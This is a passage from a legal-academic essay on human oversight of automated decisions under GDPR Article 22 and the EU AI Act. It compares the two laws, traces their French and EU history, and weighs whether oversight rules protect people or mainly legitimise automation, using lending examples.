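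The provider must document its assessment before it sells the system, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration but deleted two of the required items, including a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk. Outsiders can still see in the database which condition the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

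The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make the exemption harder to abuse. Classification depends on the use that the provider intends, judged by its instructions, advertising and technical documents together. A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes them. It also cannot do so by splitting its software into harmless-looking parts. According to a briefing on the legal site Mondaq, the guidelines treat connected systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A bank that buys a tool for sorting letters and starts using it to pick out applicants for refusal can itself acquire the duties of a provider.

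Under the guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields explains, a human in the process cannot by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category, because oversight is a duty for systems already in it. But the nature and degree of that involvement may support the argument that the system only prepares a decision. So a provider can cite the clerks who will work with its software as a reason why it need not design the software for human oversight. The strength of that argument depends on what the clerks actually do, but the provider has to make it before the first sale, when nobody can know that.

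### The two laws compared

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Oversight under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the duty | The controller | The provider, for design and instructions; the deployer, for staff and use |
| What triggers it | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A high-risk AI system, even if a person decides |
| What the affected person can claim | Human intervention, a hearing for her view, and a chance to contest the decision | Notice and an explanation, but no human review |
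| Whether full automation is forbidden | Yes, unless an exception applies | No, apart from the rules on biometric identification |
| When a human must act | After the decision, if an exception applies and the person asks | At no fixed point; the overseer must be able to step in during use |

An online lender could comply with Article 14 and still let its software decide nearly every application alone. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a month. A trained officer watches a dashboard that flags unusual patterns, shows the main factors behind each result, and displays a warning against relying on the score too readily. She can reverse any refusal and halt the software at any time. She therefore has every ability Article 14 lists, even if she opens only 200 files and the software decides the other 9,800 without her.

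The wording of the Act supports this reading. Article 14 adjusts the oversight to a system's level of autonomy, and Article 26 mentions systems that "make decisions" alongside those that assist. The two-person check on biometric matches would also be strange if somebody already had to confirm every output of every high-risk system. A strict regulator might object that one officer cannot "effectively" oversee so many refusals. That objection could justify raising the officer's sample from 200 files to 2,000, but it is hard to see how it would create a duty to read all 10,000.

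The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the lender also needs an exception under Article 22 for the 9,800 decisions and must offer a review to applicants who want one. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning for oversight take cues from the GDPR's requirement of human intervention. This seems sensible for training staff, but the tasks differ, because a GDPR reviewer considers one applicant's objection, while the AI Act overseer may be looking at a refusal rate.

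Article 22 also covers some software that the AI Act does not. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its output, and the European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that not every automated decision-making system fits this definition. The age limit that brought the lender Svea Ekonomi under Article 22 in Finland probably would not count as an AI system under the Act.

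### Standards, guidance and the 2026 amendment

Providers will look to technical standards for much of what Article 14 leaves open. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

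DIN, the German standards institute, published a draft of the standard on human oversight in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and not specific to any sector. It is therefore unlikely to specify how many refusals one bank officer can sensibly oversee. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have also introduced an exceptional fast track for AI standards, which skips the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. If the oversight standard takes that route, even well-founded objections to the draft will have to wait for the next version.

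The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidelines on the requirements for those systems, including human oversight, are still to come. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline on Article 14.

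The 2026 amendment did not change Articles 14, 26 or 86, or the exemption in Article 6(3). It added three paragraphs to Article 6, but these concern safety components in products. It also requires the Commission's future guidelines to cover Article 26, which could help clarify what "necessary support" means.

Other changes affect oversight indirectly. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent because Article 26 separately requires it. The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it may limit requirements for AI in regulated products because other EU product law protects people at least as well. Those requirements include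 Article 14, but the change does not affect loan software.

The amendment also adjusted the treatment of older systems, which could matter more to borrowers. The Act covers a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Private banks have no such deadline, so if a bank buys scoring software in 2027 and the design stays the same, Article 14 may never apply to that software.

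## The view that these laws write down a norm of human authority

On this view, Europeans had long taken it for granted that people would be judged by other people, and legislators put this into law once computers made it possible to decide without a person. Its supporters cite the legislators' reasons for writing the rules and the moral reasons for having them. They accept that neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's oversight rules require a bank to have someone read every application its software refuses, but they add that a law can change what people expect even if regulators seldom enforce it.

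### A French scandal and a French law

In early 1974 the French press attacked SAFARI, a government project to link public files on citizens through a single identifying number. The prime minister told government departments not to link any more files without his permission, and in November the president set up a commission to propose safeguards. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had harmed anyone's liberties. It was more worried about the future, partly because people believed that computers could not be wrong. Computer results would therefore carry an authority that the people using them would usually find convenient to invoke. The commission did not object to officials using a computer to prepare a decision, provided that they really exercised their judgement before taking it. But it considered that leaving the assessment of human situations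 entirely to the machine would be an abdication (*démission*).

The government's 1976 bill covered only courts and public authorities. Parliament extended it to private organisations (Djeffal, 2020, *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*). The final text, printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), forbids any administrative or private decision that assesses human conduct based solely on an automated profile. Courts may not base such an assessment on a profile even in part. The next article gives people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning that an organisation's computers have used against them.

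Djeffal also describes the parliamentary report behind the law. French legislators had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States and worried that decisions would lose their "humane character". They accepted that human decisions can also be wrong, but they were troubled by a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where somebody has to interpret the law. This gives the view considerable support, because a concern about responsibility remains even when software becomes more accurate than officials.

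The French evidence has two weaknesses. First, it shows what a commission and some legislators thought, and not all of them agreed. Communist senators who introduced a rival bill in October 1977 objected that the government cared less about protecting liberties than about giving automated processing an official standing. Second, the older custom that the law supposedly recorded does not prove that anyone felt bound by a norm. Before computers, a loan officer judged every applicant because nothing else could, so the practice fit a norm by what Koh calls coincidence.

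### From the French rule to the GDPR

The European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990) contained a similar rule, without exceptions, for the whole European Community. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the Commission's reason, which was that people have an interest in participating in decisions that matter to them and lose all influence if powerful institutions decide solely on the basis of their "data shadow".

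When the Commission amended the proposal in 1992, it gave another reason. It said a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate his own responsibilities. The French commission had made much the same point seventeen years earlier. The Commission's example was an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test. The European Parliament had wanted to allow such decisions if the person consented, but the Commission refused because a job-seeker is in no position to bargain.

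Its remarks on lending went further than Article 22 does today. A bank could approve loans on a score alone, but if the score was bad, it had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of her case. A person would then have reviewed the application before the bank refused it, not only if the applicant objected to the refusal.

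The 1992 warning describes an official who is already part of the decision and fails to do his job, so a rule against *solely* automated decisions does not obviously apply to him. Bygrave reads "solely" to cover any decision on which nobody exercised real influence, even if a person formally took it. If that is right, the rule covers the clerk who signs whatever the software recommends, which matches the reason given for it. But Bygrave also reads the right modestly, as requiring an organisation facing an objection to review the criteria behind its decision critically, but allowing it to keep them afterwards.

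The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), whose preamble describes data-processing systems as "designed to serve man", required every member state to adopt a rule on automated decisions. By then the rule had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. According to Djeffal, governments had disagreed over whether to include the rule at all. The Commission's 2012 draft of a replacement for the directive brought back an exception for consent, which the Commission had rejected twenty years before. In 2014 Parliament sought a stricter rule that would forbid significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated profiling and require a human assessment that included an explanation. That wording would have covered most scores that a person signs off on. The 2016 compromise dropped "or predominantly".

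One can read these forty years as the history of a norm that survived every redrafting, or of a ban that each redrafting weakened. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* finds Article 22 stronger as worded than the 1995 rule, though with doubts. Djeffal thinks legislators changed their minds about the technology. In the 1970s they were writing about a distant danger, but by 2012 people were using these services and the Commission did not want to hamper them. The drafting history is therefore good evidence of legislators' motives up to 1992, but much weaker evidence of their motives in 2016, when they were also trying to protect a market.

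### Authority over the rules: the French ruling of 2018

The Constitutional Council's 2018 ruling on algorithms in public decisions followed a challenge by French senators, who argued that officials would be giving up their power of judgement and, with self-learning systems, their power to make rules as well. The judges rejected this argument for ordinary algorithms, because officials set the rules and criteria in advance and the software only applies them. But they did not allow algorithms that revise their own rules, because an authority cannot explain rules it does not control.

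Defenders of the norm can fairly cite this ruling in support, since the judges insisted on human control just after parliament had extended automation. But the control they required is over the rules. An official must approve the formula for a housing benefit, but nobody has to look at the claimant. Having authority over a machine is different from judging a person, and the view should be clearer about which of these the norm demands.

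### Personhood in Europe, objectivity in the United States

Automation alone does not explain these laws, since the United States computerised at least as early and did not adopt them. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, attributes the difference to political culture. European law treated automated processing as a threat to the dignity of the people whose data it used, and so gave them a right to human involvement. American law promoted full automation because it treated computers as fair and objective.

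American credit rules reflect the second attitude. The federal regulation on equal credit opportunity lets a lender use an applicant's age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as old age does not count against the applicant. It gives less freedom to a loan officer who relies on his own judgement. The lawmakers evidently thought the officer was more likely to discriminate than the scoring system, which was reasonable given the history of American lending.

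The contrast supports the view by showing that the European rule reflects a choice, but it also limits the norm to one part of the world. The contrast may also be fading. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) sees American law moving towards such a right, especially in criminal justice, but finds that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. In an earlier article, Jones criticised laws that focus on automation for neglecting how far people and machines depend on each other. She wrote that humans "will always be in the loop". If so, a right to a human in the loop means little until someone specifies which human and what that person must do.

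### Dignity

The argument from dignity holds that people are entitled to be considered as individuals when someone makes a serious decision about them. Scoring software cannot consider an applicant this way because it judges her by the records of people who resemble her. On this view, an automatic refusal wrongs her even if the prediction is correct, and only another person's attention can put that right. Bygrave suggests that the insult of being judged by a machine might itself be a significant effect in law, at least if she had no reason to expect it. He adds that this depends on whether many other people would find her feelings reasonable, not on her feelings alone.

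One objection is that clerks also put people into categories. An official who applies an income limit does not consider anyone as an individual, and few pensioners feel insulted when a table determines their pension. Defenders can reply that the norm concerns judgements of character and conduct, and the early texts support them. The French commission made an exception for decisions that have to be automatic in any case. The European Commission explained in 1992 that the rule does not cover a cash machine that refuses a customer who is over her limit, since the machine does not profile her. The reply is weaker for Article 22, whose first paragraph no longer requires a profile, although some lawyers still read that requirement into it.

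*Pixelated Person*, a critique of algorithmic personalisation, argues that profiling itself is harmful because it takes away people's control over their own lives. If so, having a clerk read the profile does not remove the harm. But the clerk can hear from the applicant what the profile leaves out, such as the reason for a missed payment two years ago. The argument from dignity therefore supports a hearing more than a clerk's signature, and a hearing before the decision more than one afterwards.

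### Answerability

French legislators and the Commission both relied on the premise that whoever makes a serious decision about someone should answer for it, which involves giving reasons they themselves accepted and taking the blame if those reasons were bad. Software can print reasons, but it has not accepted them and nobody can blame it. A person must therefore make the decision, or at least be able to overrule it.

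One objection is that the bank is responsible for its software. A court can order the bank to explain a decision, pay damages and change its practice without identifying an employee who made the decision. Adding an employee to the process can even make matters worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because he takes the blame for a system he had little control over, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to correct an algorithm's faults and assume that the result will combine the strengths of both.

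The defenders' best reply is that these are cases of responsibility without power, and the norm requires both. A fine paid by the bank also does not help a woman whose application nobody has reconsidered. A clerk who only signs therefore breaches the norm rather than partly satisfying it, and his signature makes the breach harder to see.

### Changing places with the judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect the usual defence of human judgement, that humans catch errors which machines miss, to weaken as machines improve. They therefore base their own defence on democratic equality. Citizens who are equals rule one another in turn, so anyone who judges should also be liable to be judged. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, and this affects what it means for her to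 convict. A machine can never be the defendant, so its verdict, however accurate, is not a judgement by an equal.

Many human judges are very unlikely to change places with the people they judge. A well-paid magistrate is unlikely ever to be tried for stealing food, and the director who sets a bank's lending policy will not need a small loan at a high rate. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that the roles only have to be reversible, and that the magistrate is subject to the same criminal law as the thief. That answer seems adequate for courts, and it fits the French law of 1978, which treated courts more strictly than other decision-makers.

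The argument is harder to extend to lending, because a bank does not govern its customers. It would need the further premise that large private organisations hold a power over people similar to that of a public authority. The Commission assumed this in a 1990 explanatory note, which referred to "powerful public and private institutions", but did not argue for it there. Of the moral reasons for the norm, this one depends least on how good the software is, but it also covers the fewest decisions.

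### What a seldom enforced law can do

Cass Sunstein argued in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) that laws also make statements, which can change social norms. Scholars often cite as an example the local rules that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs. The police hardly ever enforce these rules, but many owners comply, and neighbours feel entitled to complain about those who don't.

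In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), Richard McAdams explains how a law can change behavior without penalties, by helping people coordinate or by giving them information. When two drivers meet at a crossing, both want to avoid a crash, and each can tell from a sign what the other will probably do. Smokers learn from a smoking ban that more people object to their smoke than they had supposed, and those who care about other people's opinion smoke elsewhere.

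The theory makes testable predictions about Article 22. Software suppliers, auditors and compliance officers all need a shared idea of a proper refusal, so their procedures should become similar even in countries where regulators rarely impose fines. Managers who know of the rule should begin to treat a refusal that no person has read as something they have to excuse. The law should have little effect on people who have never heard of it, which probably includes most borrowers. If banks add reviewers only after a fine, that would count against the theory.

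The theory can also count against the view. A statute with wide exceptions sends a mixed message, and a manager who reads that automation is lawful when necessary for a contract may conclude that automation is normal.

### Whether people want a human to decide

The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults in December 2022 about AI in hiring. Some 71 per cent opposed letting AI make the final decision, and 7 per cent favoured it. Fewer people, 41 per cent, opposed using AI to review applications, and 28 per cent favoured it. This comes close to the human-authority norm, since people objected more to AI making the decision than to AI assisting with it. 47 per cent expected AI to be better than humans at treating all applicants alike, and 15 per cent expected it to be worse, so a belief that humans are fairer does not explain the opposition.

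In late 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 4,010 adults in Britain what would make them more comfortable with AI. Fifty-nine per cent chose clear procedures for appealing to a human, which was among the most popular answers.

Experiments that present people with particular decisions give less consistent results. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) showed scenarios to 958 people in the Netherlands, who often rated decisions by AI as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan (2024) let participants choose who should redistribute money among them, and more than 60 per cent preferred an algorithm to a human, yet they viewed the decisions made by humans more favourably. These results suggest that the preference for humans depends on the task, although small sums in an online experiment are a poor guide to how people would feel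 about losing a home loan.

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, and that the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons they could follow. People may therefore want a human partly for the chance to speak and to get an answer they can understand.

The American figures are evidence that a norm exists, but they make it harder to argue that law shaped it, because most Americans have no general right like Article 22. They also suggest that Jones's contrast holds more for legislators than for the public. The surveys date from when few people had used AI much, so opinion may have moved in either direction since.

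### What the view must show

The norm is satisfied if a person who answers for the decision can overrule it, so defenders of this view don't have to prove that a loan officer reads all 10,000 applications. They do have to show that a refused applicant can reach someone who has the time and power to change the result, and who uses that power when the software is wrong. Reviewers who nearly always confirm mistaken scores have abdicated in the French commission's sense, even if they were present throughout.

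Defenders of this view must also account for the exceptions. Most norms have exceptions, and Bhorat's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* claims only a qualified right. But an exception leaves a norm intact only while people feel they have to justify using it. The norm is no longer intact if banks with loan officers in every branch routinely declare automation necessary.

The view also needs evidence of conduct that no regulator compelled, such as a lender keeping human review for loans where the law doesn't require it. The view could still be correct if an amendment permitted more automated decisions, but not if the amendment did not require anyone to have the power to reverse them.

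## The view that these laws legitimise automation

Critics of these laws think their main effect is to quiet objections to automated decisions while leaving the decisions as they were. For example, a bank that wants software to decide on loans is likely to face the objection that nobody should lose a home because of a number. Under these laws, the bank can reply that a member of staff takes part in every decision, or will review a decision if the applicant asks. Communist senators in France held an early version of this view in 1977, when they accused the government of wanting to give automated processing an official standing.

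On this view, the laws can legitimise automation even if everyone acts in good faith. Legislators may want real human control, the bank may believe it provides that control, and the clerk may try hard to do the job. This happens if people cannot do what the law requires of them but everyone carries on as if they could. The bank then uses software that it might not have dared to use without a human involved, and anyone who wants the software withdrawn is told that a human is already in charge.

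### Green's survey of oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, made a detailed case for this view from 41 documents on how people should use or oversee algorithms in the public sector. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and followed up academic articles and news stories. Of the documents, 23 were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten were manuals, policies or court cases on two controversial kinds of American risk assessment: the scores that judges use in bail and sentencing, and a tool that Allegheny County uses to screen reports of child neglect.

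He then sorted them by their main principle. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, including the GDPR and laws from Kenya and Brazil. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Canada's federal directive, for instance, reserves the final decision to a human where the effect on people is likely to be high. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information themselves.

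This sample is not representative. Green picked the risk assessments because they were controversial, and their makers had strong reasons to stress discretion. But his argument depends only on such policies being common and resting on the same untested assumption.

Green first criticises the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, arguing that they mostly cannot. Rules on "solely" automated decisions do not cover many of the most disputed government systems, because an official already makes the final decision. Officials with full discretion often use it badly. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. The measures meant to make human input "meaningful" do not help much either. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training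 reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

Green's explanation for this is that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. A loan officer may know things the software does not, such as why an applicant missed a payment, but Green argues that seeing a score changes how people weigh everything else. In experiments, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight than they otherwise would have. A loan officer who has already seen a bad score may therefore take the applicant's explanation for an excuse.

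Green's second criticism is that oversight rules lend legitimacy to systems that do not deserve it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required judges to use their discretion and to be shown a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because scores are useless if they may not change sentences, and the court's worries about errors and bias remain if they may. This is a little unfair to the court, since a factor can matter to sentencing in general without having changed the sentence in a particular case. But he is right that discretion did not make COMPAS more accurate.

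Austria's employment service is a plainer example. It praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that assessed job seekers. When critics objected, it called the algorithm merely a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

### The nominal reviewer

The simplest way for such a law to fail is evasion, since a bank can avoid the rule by adding a person who only signs the automated decisions. Bygrave described the underlying weakness in 2000, when he compared the right in the 1995 directive to a house of cards because the whole right fell if any one of several conditions was not met.

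He also criticised the directive's exception for contracts, which was based on the assumption that people who get what they asked for have nothing to complain about. Software might grant a woman a loan but ignore some details of her situation. She may be content and never learn that a fuller assessment would have given her a larger loan on better terms.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, coined the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are effectively automated because the human in them only rubber-stamps the results. In his three cases, people carried formal responsibility for results they could hardly influence. The driver of a partly self-driving car needs about ten seconds to regain basic control and thirty to forty to regain adequate control, which is too long in an emergency. EU border guards have on average twelve seconds to assess a traveller, and Wagner doubts,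 based partly on private conversations, that an officer would ignore a computer's recommendation to search someone. Facebook's outsourced moderators had a few seconds for each item. None of these cases concerns lending.

Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation: too little time, too little training, heavy personal liability, poor support, work in which the person adapts to the system, missing information, and authority that the person seldom uses. The clerk who signs whatever the software recommends shows at least three of these signs if he has two minutes for each file, sees little besides the score, and has not disagreed with it all year. Liability is the most revealing sign, because a bank that holds the clerk responsible for bad decisions but gives him no time to examine them probably employs him to take the blame.

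Wagner would extend the rules for full automation to quasi-automation, so that an employer gains nothing by adding a nominal reviewer and has a reason to give real ones more time and training. This would close the gap in the wording. But Wagner expects a real reviewer to disagree with the machine regularly, and Green thinks such disagreement usually makes decisions worse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 automatic refusals are mistakes. A clerk who reverses 100 refusals at random will correct about two mistakes and grant about 98 loans that the bank should have refused, which does more damage than signing every refusal. So critics who agree about the law can disagree about whether the bank needs a stronger reviewer or better software.

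Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues more bluntly that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections merely by setting up review departments. He adds that a company with enough staff to review its decisions properly would not need to automate them. Both points go too far. A department that reviews refusals after a complaint supplies one of the safeguards that Article 22 requires, and the bank remains subject to that article. A company could also need automation and still have enough staff for proper review if they examined only the refusals, as the European Commission wanted lenders to do in 1992, or only the doubtful cases.

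### Who takes the blame

A nominal reviewer can also help the bank by taking the blame when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops its account of misplaced blame from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters, and the official inquiry found problems throughout the system. The operators had become a moral crumple zone, taking blame that would otherwise have damaged the technology's reputation.

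Elish finds the same pattern in the certification of autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although research shows that people take over badly in an emergency. When the handover fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned. Article 14 of the AI Act could have a similar effect in a bank. The provider meets its obligation by enabling the loan officer to reverse refusals. If she then lets a thousand wrong refusals through, the software may still conform to the law, and she appears to be at fault.

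Something similar happened in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Green recounts that the companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief also blamed the officers' investigation rather than the technology, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Elish does not claim that every automated system shifts blame in this way, and she writes more about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, than about legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known that it was malfunctioning, the facts came out slowly, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Lending is more like this than like a plane crash. A single refusal gets no press coverage, and the GDPR places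 its duties on the bank as controller, regardless of who signed the refusal letter. The danger in a bank is more likely to be internal. For instance, managers might discipline the clerks who signed the letters after a journalist finds that the software refused almost everyone in one district.

Blame can also shift to the machine. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for using a technology to obscure one's own moral responsibility, so that others do not demand an account of the results. A manager who chose the cut-off score could obscure their responsibility by blaming the software when an applicant complains and the clerk when an inspector visits.

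### Compliance on paper

When a law requires "suitable measures" or "necessary support", the organisation that has to provide them is usually the first to decide what they are. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers dealt with a similarly open-ended law, the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) explains that employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies. These spread among employers, although many did little against discrimination. Lawyers began to recommend them as protection against lawsuits, and eventually judges took their presence as a sign that the employer did not discriminate, though no statute required them. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to govern end up shaping what it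 requires.

In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on a representative sample of federal employment discrimination decisions from the Act's first 35 years. They recorded whether judges mentioned an employer's procedures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them, meaning that the judges inferred from the procedures that there had been no discrimination, without asking if they worked. Over time, judges more often treated the procedures as relevant and deferred to them. Krieger and colleagues then found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The effect was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, so sympathy for business is unlikely to explain it. This is only a correlation, though, and some judges may have sided with the employer first and cited its procedures afterwards.

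Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives of firms that sell compliance products, and watched demonstrations of those products. In his account, two kinds of rule are easy to weaken in practice. Unclear rules leave their interpretation to compliance staff, who tend to think first of the company's risks. Procedural rules are clear, but software can produce the required records whether or not anyone is better protected. Those records can also be inaccurate. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* compared the privacy policies of more than 2,500 apps with where the apps sent data and found discrepancies.

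A bank could follow this pattern without breaking any rule it knows of. It could write an oversight policy, give its clerks an hour's online course on automation bias, and add a box for them to tick to confirm they have considered the whole file. If an inspector asked for evidence, the bank could produce the policy, the attendance list and several thousand ticked boxes, but none of these would show whether a clerk had ever changed a result.

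It is less certain that European judges would accept this, because Edelman's evidence comes from American employment cases. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU based its ruling on how lenders used the score rather than on how the agency described it. Some procedures also change outcomes. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which diversity training did little for women and minorities, but agreements that held employers to hiring and promotion targets brought more of them into management. A bank that had to report how many wrong refusals its reviewers had caught would face similar pressure.

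### Justifying the algorithm first

Green would hold an agency's leaders accountable for the choice to use an algorithm, before any official has to work with it. He does not propose letting algorithms run without human oversight or banning them all.

In the first stage of his proposal, the agency writes a report to justify the algorithm. He would prohibit some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they became. For the rest, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests, software can do most of the deciding. If it needs much discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases people decide by default, and the algorithm may assist them only if research shows that it improves their decisions.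 The agency must also test people and software together, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without their approval. Green models this stage on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology, and on the procedure by which American federal agencies publish draft regulations for comment.

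Green's proposal is meant for governments. A city council could hardly vote on a private bank's scoring software, though a financial regulator might take the council's place. Green thinks machine learning may suit decisions that are purely predictions. If a bank only wants to know who will repay, and its software has passed the tests, his proposal could therefore favour automatic refusals over decisions by a clerk, a result some of his admirers would dislike.

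Lawmakers have since adopted part of what Green proposed. Green found no policy that required tests of people and algorithms together before use. Article 27 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires public bodies, and lenders that use credit scoring, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it and to describe how people will oversee it. It does not require an experiment or public approval. The Act also aims to make overseers aware of automation bias, but Green's evidence suggests that this is not enough.

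Green concedes that it is an open question how far oversight could improve with better design. Reviewers do better if they must make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and one evaluation found that staff in Allegheny County overrode many erroneous scores. But he maintains that even perfect reviewers would make a system that is unjust in itself look respectable. This objection may hold for police surveillance, but it is weaker against loan software, unless one thinks that credit scoring is unjust even when the scores are accurate.

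### Does regulating a practice legitimise it?

People don't take the regulation of tobacco sales as a recommendation to smoke. Where regulation does make people trust something, the trust may be deserved, as when diners rely on kitchen inspectors who do their job. The critics must therefore mean that oversight laws make people trust automation more than the oversight justifies. Whether that is true depends on how well the human reviewers perform.

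To legitimise a practice can also mean to make it lawful, and in this sense the charge mostly fails. According to Bygrave, fewer than a handful of countries had a rule on automated decisions before the 1995 directive, so in most of Europe the directive limited a freedom that banks already had. The critics have a stronger case in France, where a later statute gave public authorities more room to automate than the law of 1978 had.

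It is harder to settle whether the laws made automation more acceptable, because that depends on what would have happened without them. Lenders would probably have automated anyway, as American ones did, since software costs less than clerks. In that case the laws left refused applicants somewhat better off, because Article 22 gives them a right to a review. Critics instead compare the laws with a world in which legislators could not reassure themselves that a human would review decisions, and had to decide whether the software was good enough to use. The European Parliament's 2014 wording shows that stricter law was conceivable. But Green's examples are of officials who cite human oversight to defend a system, and they do not include an agency that would have given up its system without that defence. The Wisconsin ruling comes closest, because the court made discretion a condition of using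 COMPAS, but the judges might have found some other condition.

### What courts can repair

Defenders of these laws reply that a weak rule is worth having because courts can tighten it later. The history of Article 22 supports them. FIDIS, an EU research project, looked for case law on the 1995 rule that preceded it and found none. Bygrave, who had compared that rule to a house of cards, still valued it for the principle it laid down and thought it might become harder to topple as profiling spread. In the SCHUFA judgment of 2023, the CJEU tightened Article 22 without any change to its text. The court could not have done so if lawmakers had left the rule out because it was weak.

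This reply has limits. Courts act only when somebody sues, and the woman in the SCHUFA case waited five years from her complaint to the ruling. That ruling may not help against a bank that builds its own scoring software. Judges can read the exception for contracts narrowly, but they cannot delete it. Edelman's work suggests that courts can also relax a rule. American judges grew more deferential as employers' procedures became familiar, and judges may likewise find a bank's review desk more convincing once every bank has one.

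### Evidence that would decide the matter

The critics make a causal claim that could turn out to be false. They need to show that reviewers usually miss the software's mistakes even when they have the time and authority to correct them. If only hurried reviewers miss them, the law needs better enforcement, and Wagner's remedy would be enough.

Proponents of this view also need cases in which an organisation adopted or kept an automated system because it could say that a person reviewed the decisions. The best evidence would be internal records, such as minutes of a meeting where managers dropped their doubts about a scoring model after the legal department suggested having a person sign off on its decisions. Their case would be stronger if regulators and judges accepted such sign-offs without asking what the reviewers did. Evidence that banks had abandoned automated refusals because proper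 review cost too much would count against the view, since the law would then have held automation back.

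## The view that contesting a decision matters more than who makes it

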